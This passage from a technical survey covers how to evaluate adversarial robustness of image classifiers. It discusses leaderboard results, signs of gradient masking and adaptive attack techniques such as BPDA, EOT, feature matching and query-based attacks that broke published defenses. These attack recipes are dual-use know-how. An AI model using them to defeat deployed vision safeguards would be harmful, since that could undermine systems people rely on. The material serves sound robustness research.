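- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. This rules out defenses that round the input to a few coarse levels, for example.
- It gives the same output each time for the same input.
- It doesn't solve an optimization problem during each prediction, because computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive.

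Croce and colleagues argue that defenses outside these rules mostly make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, but they concede that the rules may bias the ranking. A tester can also use the rules to judge when AutoAttack's score stops being a reasonable estimate. The purification defenses of the previous section break at least the second rule, so they need attacks of their own. Even for permitted networks, AutoAttack warns when its result may be unreliable, and the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has measured.

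On 2 April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with a robust accuracy of 0% for an undefended network. The entry is a large conventional network, WideResNet-94-16, adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports just over 60% robust accuracy on ImageNet with an adversarially trained Swin Transformer, a network that relates distant parts of an image to each other. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports an AutoAttack result 11.4 points above the previous ℓ∞ record. Since that record was near 60%, the newer figure is about 71%.

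### How much the architecture adds

All these leaders rely on adversarial training, and the CIFAR-10 entries suggest that most of the improvement came from data and training. WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14% in 2020 without extra data. By 2023, the same architecture had reached 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images and a newer training recipe. A redesigned version, RaWideResNet-70-16, also with 50 million synthetic images, scored 71.07%, a gain of 0.38 points, or 38 of the 10,000 test images. That gain is statistically significant only if the two networks' results differ on fewer than about 375 images.

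Network size seems to matter more. Two entries by one team used 300 million synthetic images, and the larger network beat the smaller by 2.12 points. None of these comparisons has the matched baseline needed to support a claim about an architecture, so they only show roughly how large the differences are.

Architecture makes a clearer difference on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small changes to the architecture and training scheme significantly affected robustness. The most notable change replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a short series of convolutions. This improved robustness to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training, and to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks even more. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training works much better on Transformers than on convolutional networks. But Wang's record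 came from a plain vision Transformer trained on a far larger dataset, so design may again matter less than scale.

Comparisons between architectures can also change with the budget. One earlier benchmark found Transformers more robust than convolutional networks and another found no difference, a disagreement that Liu and colleagues attribute to the different budgets. They instead use a robustness curve, which plots accuracy against the size of the allowed change. If a modified network shows an advantage at 8/255 but not at 4/255 or 12/255, that advantage deserves some suspicion.

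### Several norms and kinds of change

A network's score under one norm is weak evidence of its robustness under others. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, for example, lets an attacker change one color value by half the brightness range, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids. Real attackers can also bend an image slightly or shift its colors, and neither norm describes these changes well.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. The types included ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, color shifts, small movements of pixels, elastic distortion and changes to an image's JPEG compression. Some of these are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues scored each network relative to a specialist:

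$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of the tested network under the attack}}{\text{accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against that attack}}$$

The best average score over the 180 attacks was 67.76. The best worst-case score, meaning a network's lowest score on any of the attacks, was 3.30. If a specialist gets 60% of images right under some attack, a score of 3.30 corresponds to an accuracy of 2%. Every network's worst-case accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing at random among ten classes. The test was lenient in that it used the same attack on every image when finding a network's worst case. An attacker who picks the best of the 180 for each image would do at least as well.

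The three networks with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average score and had the lowest clean accuracies of all 16. Elastic distortion was among the hardest attacks to resist, and no network scored above 38.48 on it. In separate experiments, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Dai and colleagues suggest that bigger networks overfit to the attacks they are trained on. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness on leading networks, which is consistent with these results but needs confirmation.

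These results don't refute a claim limited to ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, but they do mean that calling any of the 16 networks "robust" without stating a threat model would be false.

### What AutoAttack can settle for a new architecture

AutoAttack can end a test early. If a designer claims a 3-point gain and AutoAttack leaves only a 1-point gap on a large enough sample, the claim has failed. Results from a weaker attack don't change this, because anyone can check the adversarial examples AutoAttack found.

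A high score is much harder to interpret. The RobustBench entries include several conventional, adversarially trained networks that their designers also tested with a further attack, MultiTargeted, which lowered the AutoAttack figure by at most 0.13 points. Networks with modified architectures have fared worse. MeanSparse adds an operator to an already trained network that sets an internal feature to its mean when the two are close. Another defense adds a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. The last row comes from the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-100, and the others from the ranking for CIFAR-10.

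| Modification | Base network | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-100) | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Under AutoAttack, all four modifications appear to help, by between 1 and nearly 5 points. After further attacks, all four modified networks score below the networks they started from. This leaves no evidence of a gain, though it doesn't prove that the modifications do harm, since each figure is only an upper bound. People tend to run extra attacks on the entries they doubt, so the table probably overstates how often an apparent gain disappears under further attacks.

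The further attacks were simple. For MeanSparse, the attackers ran APGD with a smooth substitute for the added operator's gradient. For the neural ODE block, they also used adversarial examples that APGD had generated on the unmodified base network. Any tester with a matched baseline can run this transfer attack in an afternoon, and it should be part of the first pass for every modified architecture. On k-Winners-Take-All, running Square Attack with 30 restarts, alongside one run of APGD, cut robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

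Confirming a network's robust accuracy also requires a lower bound, which only a mathematical proof can give. One small five-layer network on the leaderboard has both bounds. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, and a proof guarantees at least 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, about half that of the leaders. Designers of new architectures seldom have such a proof, so they have reason to try stronger attacks when a network scores well on AutoAttack.

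## Checking whether a failed attack means a robust network

When an attack finds no adversarial example, either none exists within the budget or the attack missed one. The measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases. A common reason for a miss is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradients don't lead the attack to them. A new architecture can cause this by accident, because anything that makes a network harder to differentiate also makes it harder to attack with gradients. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) points out that hiding the gradients doesn't stop an attacker from constructing adversarial examples.

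### Three forms of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues distinguished three forms of masking in defended networks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the kind of design that causes each one.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the network contains a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a network rounds every input value to 0 or 1 before classifying the image. A value of 0.49 becomes 0. The rounding function is flat there, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack leaves the value unchanged, even though raising it to 0.51 would change the rounded value to 1. JPEG compression also rounds values and has the same effect. Numerical problems can shatter gradients too, as with the oversized logits in the previous section.

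Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the network or its preprocessing. If a defense shifts and rotates each image at random, the gradient differs from run to run, so a step that raises the loss for one rotation may lower it for the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defense runs a network many times and feeds each output into the next pass, as some purification defenses do. The gradient of the whole chain is the product of the gradients of its steps. If each of 100 steps shrinks the gradient to 0.8 times its size, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it remains. If each step enlarges it to 1.2 times its size, it grows by a factor of about 80 million.

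Networks without unusual components can also mask gradients. Talluri reports that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, masks them under some training settings. He also describes "imbalanced gradients", where one term of the loss dominates and pushes the attack in a poor direction. An attack designed for that problem outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

### Checks on how the attack behaves

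Robust accuracy should fall as the attack takes more steps, and then level off. A multi-step attack should also beat FGSM, which uses the gradient only once. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) lists FGSM beating the multi-step attack as a sign of masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) also treats a very large advantage for the multi-step attack as suspicious, because it suggests that the gradient at the original image points in an unhelpful direction. This is a weaker sign, because FGSM can fail simply because the loss is curved, as it did in the two-value example.

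Robust accuracy should also fall toward zero as ε grows. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. At an ℓ∞ budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray, so no classifier can score above 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. A higher score at that budget proves the attack is failing. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) also plots the loss under FGSM against ε and treats a roughly straight rise as evidence against gradient masking. But an attack that misses 5% of images at every moderate budget can still produce a normal curve.

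An unbounded attack, which can change the image by any amount, should succeed almost every time, because it can turn the image into one of another class. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran unbounded APGD attacks on ten images for each of six published defended classifiers. The attacks failed on two to five of the ten images for five of the classifiers, and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues conclude that the evaluations of these classifiers are unreliable. They did not find a stronger bounded attack, so the failures give reason to doubt the attack but don't show that the reported robust accuracies were wrong.

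White-box attacks should beat black-box and transfer attacks, but they did not on k-Winners-Take-All. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found the same warning sign in two other defenses. The black-box Square Attack was stronger than white-box AutoAttack on CAAA, and RayS, another black-box attack, was stronger on SODEF. RobustBench flags entries on which Square Attack beats the gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues warn that this flag will miss some faulty evaluations, because searching without gradients is difficult and computationally demanding. If both kinds of attack fail on a vulnerable network, their ranking may look normal.

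Random search within the budget should not find errors on images where the gradient attack failed. A single such error proves that the gradient attack missed something, but finding none means very little, as the linear example showed.

Finally, a plot of the loss around an image should show a surface smooth enough for an attack to follow. The tester takes the sign of the gradient, *g*, and a perpendicular direction, *h*, and computes the loss at

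$$x'=x+\alpha g+\beta h$$

for a grid of values of α and β. Spikes, cliffs and flat areas are warning signs. There is no agreed threshold for "smooth", so *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) sensibly compares its surfaces with those of an established adversarially trained network. Such plots are easy to overinterpret. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* describes its grid as a brute-force search of the permitted region, but the grid covers only a plane through a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the loss may be higher elsewhere.

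### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned some of these checks into six indicators that software can compute. For each indicator, the last column lists a defense whose original evaluation triggered it.

| Indicator | Trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | JPEG compression |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by at least 10% very close to the image | k-Winners-Take-All |
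| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that isn't one | Random input transformations (33% of images) |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss is still improving when the attack stops | An ensemble attacked for only ten steps (100% of images) |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a substitute network but not the defended one | JPEG compression (78% of images) |
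| Unconstrained attack failure | An attack without a budget fails | Defensive distillation (ten of ten images) |

Defensive distillation is a training method that saturates the softmax, which makes the gradients numerically unstable.

For unstable predictions, let *L*₀ be the loss at the original image and *L*₁ to *L*₁₀₀ the losses at 100 random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001. The indicator triggers if

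$$V=\min\Big(1,\;\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|\Big)\ge 0.1$$

To detect incomplete optimization, the software tracks the best loss so far and divides its improvement over the last ten steps by its improvement over the whole run. The indicator triggers if the ratio is at least 1%. For example, if the best loss rises from 0 to 5.0 in 40 steps and reaches 5.2 when the run ends at step 50, the ratio is 0.2/5.2, or about 4%, so the attack needs more steps or a better step size.

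The tester checks the first two indicators on about ten images before running the full attack, to avoid attacking thousands of images with useless gradients. The tester checks the next three after the attack, and runs the unbounded attack last, if the main attack still fails for no known reason. Silent success was a widespread bug. The PGD code in the four most popular attack libraries returned the last image the attack had reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the network.

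At least one indicator triggered for the original evaluation of each of seven earlier defenses. After Pintor and colleagues fixed the faults, the robust accuracies fell from 32–95% to 0–9%, measured on 100 images per defense. No indicator triggered for an undefended network or for an adversarially trained one. But most of the seven evaluations were already known to be faulty, so these results are weak evidence of how often the indicators miss a new kind of fault. The instability test also covers only a radius of 0.001 around the image, whereas a change within the usual 8/255 budget can have a Euclidean length of 1.74. A loss that is smooth near the image but misleading farther away would not trigger it.

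### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct test is to give the attack a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter the defended network so that an adversarial example must exist, and then run the original attack on the altered network. They build it separately for each test image:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
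2. Draw random "inner" points well within the budget around the image, and one or more "boundary" points at a distance of exactly ε. The image itself counts as an inner point.
3. Run all the points through the remaining layers and record the outputs.
4. Train a new last layer on these outputs to label inner points 0 and boundary points 1. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
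5. Rescale the new layer's weights so that its logits have about the same range as the original ones.
6. Attack the image with the original method and budget. The attack succeeds if it finds any permitted input with label 1.

Every boundary point is a permitted input with label 1, so any failure must be due to the attack. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. An architectural change before the last layer stays in place, so if it masks gradients in the defended network, it will probably mask them in the test too. A defense with an unusual output stage, such as a nearest-neighbor classifier, needs a version of step 4 adapted to it, which may be impossible for some designs.

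A high score means little if the planted examples are easy to hit by chance, so Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random attack with roughly as many samples as the real attack makes queries. A score of 0.98 is good evidence if the random attack scores 0.10, but almost none if the random attack scores 0.95. Adding inner points or moving the decision boundary closer to the boundary points makes the test harder. They recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing its score with the random attack's.

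The test flagged eleven of thirteen published defenses whose original evaluations had all been too weak. One original attack found the planted example in only 4% of cases. Its code let the network's batch normalization statistics, which are used to rescale the activations, change during the attack. Freezing them and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the success rate to 100%. The same changes reduced the defense's robust accuracy from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

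In one of the two missed evaluations, the attack steered images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test can't expose that bug because the planted classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random search found more than 75% of the planted examples, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test any harder. A low score isn't conclusive either, as four of the improved attacks broke the defenses they targeted and still failed the test.

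Defenses that reject suspicious inputs need two versions of the test. In the first, the detector accepts the planted examples. In the second, it rejects them, and the attack has to find an input that triggers the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but should not pass both. For one such defense, the original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. An attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

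### The checks in two recent papers

Gonçalves and colleagues ran three of the standard checks on A3, their activation-rescaling module. Robust accuracy fell as they increased the number of PGD steps from 1 to 200 and as they raised the budget from 2/255 to 64/255. Square Attack was the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks. These results make severe masking unlikely. Gonçalves and colleagues also take the consistent gap between A3 and the baseline as evidence of a real gain, but an obstacle that weakened the attack at every strength could produce the same gap.

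Their main results contain a warning sign that these checks don't cover. Replacing PGD-20 with AutoAttack lowers the baseline's robust accuracy by 4.84 points but A3's by 11.38, which suggests that PGD works less well on A3 than on the baseline. The module's soft mask, which sets how strongly each channel is rescaled, may be responsible. A version of A3 trained with a hard on/off mask scored 6.43 points lower than the standard version under PGD-20, but only 0.45 lower under AutoAttack. The soft mask's formula includes random noise. If that noise stays on at prediction time, the gradients are stochastic and a single PGD run is a poor test.

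Gonçalves and colleagues report no loss plot, unbounded attack, unit test or attack designed for the module. The unit test would be easy to run because A3 comes before an ordinary last layer. Until someone runs these checks, the 3.00-point gain under AutoAttack is promising but unconfirmed.

Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, got a more ambiguous result when they attacked EMS-YOLO, which locates and labels objects in images. It is a spiking neural network, meaning its units communicate through on/off pulses. They measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), on which a perfect detector scores 1. Ten steps of PGD lowered mAP from 0.528 to 0.042 but removed only 29% of the detections, so the detector still drew many boxes, nearly all of them wrong. APGD with 100 steps removed 89% of the detections but left a slightly higher mAP of 0.056. A stronger attack that lowers accuracy less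 is a typical sign of masking.

Kang and Baek give three reasons to think the gradients are informative:

- Adversarial examples made on other detectors had almost no effect on EMS-YOLO, while white-box attacks did great damage.
- Adding a term to the attack that disturbs the units' internal voltages increased the relative loss of mAP from 92.0% to 94.4%. The same term had no measurable effect on three other spiking detectors.
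- Attacks with more steps removed more detections.

The increase in removed detections is the most convincing result, because the attack minimizes the total confidence of the detections, not mAP. Measured by that objective, the attack improves with more steps. Checking that accuracy falls with more steps is only useful when the attack's loss tracks the reported accuracy, which it doesn't here. The 0.014 difference in mAP may also be partly noise, since clean mAP varied by up to 0.03 between runs.

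The failed transfer is weaker evidence, because attacks may transfer poorly between such different networks whether or not gradients are masked. A pulse is either on or off, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack has to use a smooth substitute. Kang and Baek leave query-based black-box attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work. Even if its gradients are masked, EMS-YOLO is not robust, because an mAP of 0.042 already shows that it fails. It is still unclear whether the many wrong boxes are characteristic of the network or only of the attacks tried so far.

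### Why passing every check is not proof

Carlini and colleagues describe the items on their evaluation checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some useless defenses would satisfy every item. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known at the time, did not satisfy them all.

In the two-value example from the previous section, the loss is smooth and the gradient is exact, yet an attack from a bad starting point gets stuck in the wrong corner. That attack would still pass the unbounded check, because without the budget it would succeed just beyond that corner. Random restarts are enough with two input values, but with 3,072 there is no guarantee that any restart begins in the right place. An attack can also pass the unit test and still miss real adversarial examples, which may be harder to reach than planted ones.

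Interpretable gradients are even weaker evidence of robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan supported their layer-ensemble defense partly with an unbounded attack that started from a blank image and targeted a chosen class such as "cat". The resulting image had recognizable cat features, as it does for many robust networks. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced the defense's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11%. They note that an earlier defense, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients and little robustness. An unbounded attack shows which large changes make the network predict "cat", but a small change that looks nothing like a cat may still alter the label.

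## Designing an attack for the particular defense

An adaptive attack starts from how the defense works and why the standard attacks failed on it. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses using only known techniques, which they selected and fitted to each design. They also documented their reasoning and failed attempts, because earlier papers had mostly shown only the final, successful attack.

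### From source code to a working attack

Their method is a loop:

1. Read the paper and the source code. The code is often the better guide, because it shows what the defense actually computes.
2. Guess which part produces the apparent gain and why the published attacks failed. Odd results are useful clues, such as an adaptive attack that does no better than a static one.
3. Write the simplest loss whose optimum is a real adversarial example.
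4. Optimize that loss against the whole defense, including any preprocessing, and stay as close as possible to plain gradient descent.
5. Look at the inputs on which the attack fails, form a new guess and go back to step 3.

One of the thirteen defenses replaced the usual training loss. Its network turns an image into a feature vector *g*(*x*) and picks the label whose fixed center μ<sub>i</sub> is nearest. The designers had attacked it by treating the negative distances as logits and raising the cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the largest logit was near 0 and the others near −200, which saturates the softmax. Dividing the logits by a constant helped only a little, reducing accuracy from 24% to 18%. They then dropped the softmax and moved the features straight toward each wrong center in turn, by minimizing

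$$L_i(x')=\lVert g(x')-\mu_i\rVert_2^2$$

This attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 0.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The theory behind the defense was complicated, but the attack needed only the defense's rule for choosing a label.

Some defenses can be broken without a new loss. An ensemble trained to make its members disagree had a reported robust accuracy of 48.4% at a budget of 0.01. Tripling PGD's step size reduced that to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Three runs per image lowered it to 7%, and repeated runs of a different attack, which moves along the decision boundary toward the original image, lowered it to 0%.

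### Why simple losses work better

In every case, Tramèr and colleagues' attack was simpler than the adaptive attack in the original paper. When a simple attack fails, there are few possible causes to check. Failure is harder to diagnose when the loss has several terms, which can also pull the image in different directions.

One detector rejected images whose predictions changed under random noise, as well as images that needed too many attack steps to change label. Its designers attacked it with a sum of four loss terms, and the term for fooling the classifier probably drowned out the rest. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial example *x′* with high confidence and searched the line between it and the original image:

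$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x$$

The attack raised α when a point on the line was too sensitive to noise and lowered it when the point was too far from the decision boundary. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the attacked images.

A loss should also be consistent, meaning that a higher value always gives a stronger attack. Another defense computes a separate score *h*<sub>i</sub> for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong labels. Suppose the correct label scores 5 and the best wrong label scores 2. Adding 4 to both raises this loss from 2 to 6 without changing the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong label *t* and increased the difference between its score and the highest other score, *h*<sub>t</sub> − max<sub>i≠t</sub> *h*<sub>i</sub>, which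 is positive exactly when *t* has the highest score. Trying every wrong label this way reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, with the defense set to reject 5% of clean images.

These are rules of thumb, and an attack can succeed without following all of them. The defense EMPIR takes a majority vote of three networks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, which is not a consistent loss for a majority vote, and still cut accuracy to 1.5%.

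### Matching the technique to the architecture

| Feature of the defense | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, compression or another step with no useful derivative | Gradients are zero or undefined | Replace the step with a smooth one in the backward pass |
| Random noise, masks or crops | Gradients and labels vary from run to run | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A layer that distorts the scores but hardly changes the labels | Cross-entropy attacks fail, while label-only attacks succeed | Remove the layer, attack the rest and transfer the result |
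| A detector | Attacks fool the classifier but the detector rejects them | Match the features of a clean image, or add a detector term to the loss |
| Discontinuous activations | The loss jumps after tiny changes to the input | Estimate the slope from queries |
| A long chain of steps at prediction time | Gradients vanish, explode or need too much memory | Recompute exact gradients step by step, or use the intermediate outputs |

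#### Approximating the backward pass

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, deals with steps that have no useful derivative. Suppose *p* is such a step at the start of the network and *q* is a differentiable function with *q*(*x*) ≈ *p*(*x*). The attack computes the prediction with the real *p* and uses the derivative of *q* only when it propagates the gradient back to the input. If *p* changes the image very little, *q* can be the identity function, which gives

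$$\nabla_x L\big(f(p(x)),y\big)\approx \nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=p(x)}$$

In the rounding example from the previous section, BPDA skips the rounding in the backward pass. If a larger rounded value would increase the loss, the attack raises 0.49 by 8/255 to about 0.52, which rounds to 1 instead of 0.

BPDA needs a close approximation of the preprocessing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several kinds of preprocessing and finds that blurring and JPEG compression stay near the identity, while diffusion models make larger structured changes even to clean images, so BPDA with the identity works much less well on them. Some preprocessing doesn't need BPDA. One defense compressed images with a Fourier-type transform, and Tramèr and colleagues only had to rewrite the transform in a library that computes derivatives automatically. Their attack then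 needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

#### Averaging over randomness

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) attacks the average behavior of a randomized network. If *r* stands for the network's random numbers, each step of the attack uses

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x),y\big)$$

with *n* independent draws. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, shows how much this can matter. PGD with BPDA left one version with 35% accuracy and an adversarially trained version with 50%. Averaging each gradient over 40 random masks reduced these to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training alone gives the same architecture more than 40%, so adding ME-Net made it *less* robust.

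An attack on a randomized defense has to average over the randomness within each attack step. One such defense blends the input with random other images. Its designers ran several attacks on each image and averaged the finished perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the blending and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the undefended network's 42.5%.

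#### Removing a component and transferring the attack

An ensemble based on error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of 57% at a budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at a budget of half the brightness range, where no classifier can beat chance. Its implementation passed the outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm, which is numerically very unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to a margin loss, which cut accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each wrong label from five random starts and kept any success along the way, which brought accuracy below 5%.

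A tester who attacks a simplified version of a network has to run the resulting images through the full defense, and standard attack software can make the defense look stronger than it is in this test. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested SODEF, which adds a neural ODE layer to an adversarially trained network. SODEF's designers had run AutoAttack on the network without that layer and transferred the images it returned. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so most of the transferred images were unaltered. On 1,000 images, SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% with this method and 52.2% when the testers transferred the highest-loss version of each image, whether or not it had fooled the simpler network.

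Transfer attacks work best between nearly identical networks. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can seldom refute a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy.

#### Matching features and evading detectors

Detectors often look for side effects of common attacks. PGD tends to produce images on which the network is unusually confident, while attacks that search for the smallest change produce images unusually close to the decision boundary. Feature matching avoids both by copying the internal state of a clean image. The attacker picks a clean image *x*<sub>t</sub> with a different label and minimizes

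$$L(x')=\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

where φ is the output of some internal layer. If the match is good, everything the network computes from that layer onward looks normal, including the statistics that a detector uses.

"The Odds are Odd", a detector that compares an image's logits with and without added noise, had a reported detection rate of 71.4%. An attack that matched the logits of a clean image fooled the classifier every time and reduced detection to 17%. Applying expectation over transformation (EOT) to the matching loss reduced detection to 0%. The designers had already tried EOT with little success, because they used an ordinary attack loss, which still produced overconfident predictions. Feature matching is probably less effective on adversarially trained networks, whose internal features are harder to change.

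When matching isn't practical, the attack can use a joint loss. In another version of the defense with one score per label, an ordinary classifier predicts a label and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. With *m*<sub>t</sub> for the lead of label *t* in the classifier's logits, the attack maximizes

$$L(x',t)=\begin{cases}m_t(x') & \text{if } m_t(x')<\kappa\\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

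The attack first makes the classifier predict a wrong label *t* by a small margin κ, then raises the score from the detector for *t*. If the margin falls below κ, the attack returns to fooling the classifier. The designers' own attack tried to raise the scores of wrong labels in general, although only the detector for the predicted label matters. The new attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

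#### Attacking by queries

When gradients are useless, an attacker can estimate the slope of the loss by trying nearby inputs. The standard estimate, as Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) give it in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, is

$$\hat g(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\ell(x+\mu u_i)-\ell(x)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

where ℓ is the loss computed from the output scores, the *u*<sub>i</sub> are random Gaussian directions and μ is a small distance. Random search, as in Square Attack, is simpler still.

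Some defenses counter these attacks by distorting the scores the network returns. One of them, AAA, makes the reported loss rise in places where the true loss falls. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) got around it with a random search that switches between minimizing and maximizing the reported loss whenever it gets stuck. AAA's accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 61.7% to 41.5%.

Fu et al. and Javeri et al. each propose a replacement and report better results in their own tests. Both methods leave the predicted label of every input unchanged, so every adversarial example for the undefended network still works. The methods may slow attackers who rely on scores, but they can't raise white-box robust accuracy.

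### k-Winners-Take-All

The sparse-activation defense k-Winners-Take-All was designed to make gradients useless. Suppose a layer has outputs of 3.0, 2.9 and 0.5 and keeps only the largest. The second output is set to 0 and its gradient is also 0, even though raising it from 2.9 to 3.01 would make it the largest and set the first output to 0, which can change everything computed afterwards.

The defense's paper reports 13.1% accuracy for a normally trained ResNet-18 and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The designers ran their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. They also relied on attacks transferred from a separately trained copy, which are often a weak test.

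Tramèr and colleagues started with 400 steps of PGD. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loss along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within 0.1% of the input range. The gradient was correct within each flat stretch but could not be used to predict the loss on the next one.

They concluded that the attack should measure the slope over a much wider area. Their final attack drew *M* = 20,000 random changes δ at each step, in mirrored pairs with a standard deviation σ of 8/255. Written with differences in the loss, the estimate is

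$$g(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\delta_j\big[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\big]$$

(The formula printed in the paper averages gradients instead, probably by mistake, since averaged gradients would miss the jumps and the surrounding text describes finite differences.) After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The 100 steps took about two million evaluations per image, compared with Square Attack's usual 5,000.

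For comparison, AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy on what appears to be the same adversarially trained network, judging by its clean accuracy. Sparse activations also removed the robustness that adversarial training normally gives, probably because the attack used during training couldn't find the network's adversarial examples either.

### Defenses that adapt at test time

A static network processes every input with the same weights. A test-time defense runs extra computation for each input, either to clean up the image or to adjust the network's weights or activations. Croce and colleagues re-tested nine such defenses on CIFAR-10 and compared each with the static network it was built on. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The perturbation budget is 8/255, except for the defense that corrects activations, which they tested at 2/255.

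| What the defense does at test time | Slowdown | Reported | Re-tested | Static network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a neural ODE (SODEF) | 2× | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Raises the loss summed over all labels | 46× | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Raises confidence in the predicted label | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Alters the image to satisfy an attack detector | 40× | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Restores the image's natural structure | 407× | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
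| Cleans the image with an auxiliary network | 4× | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 518× | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Corrects internal activations | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

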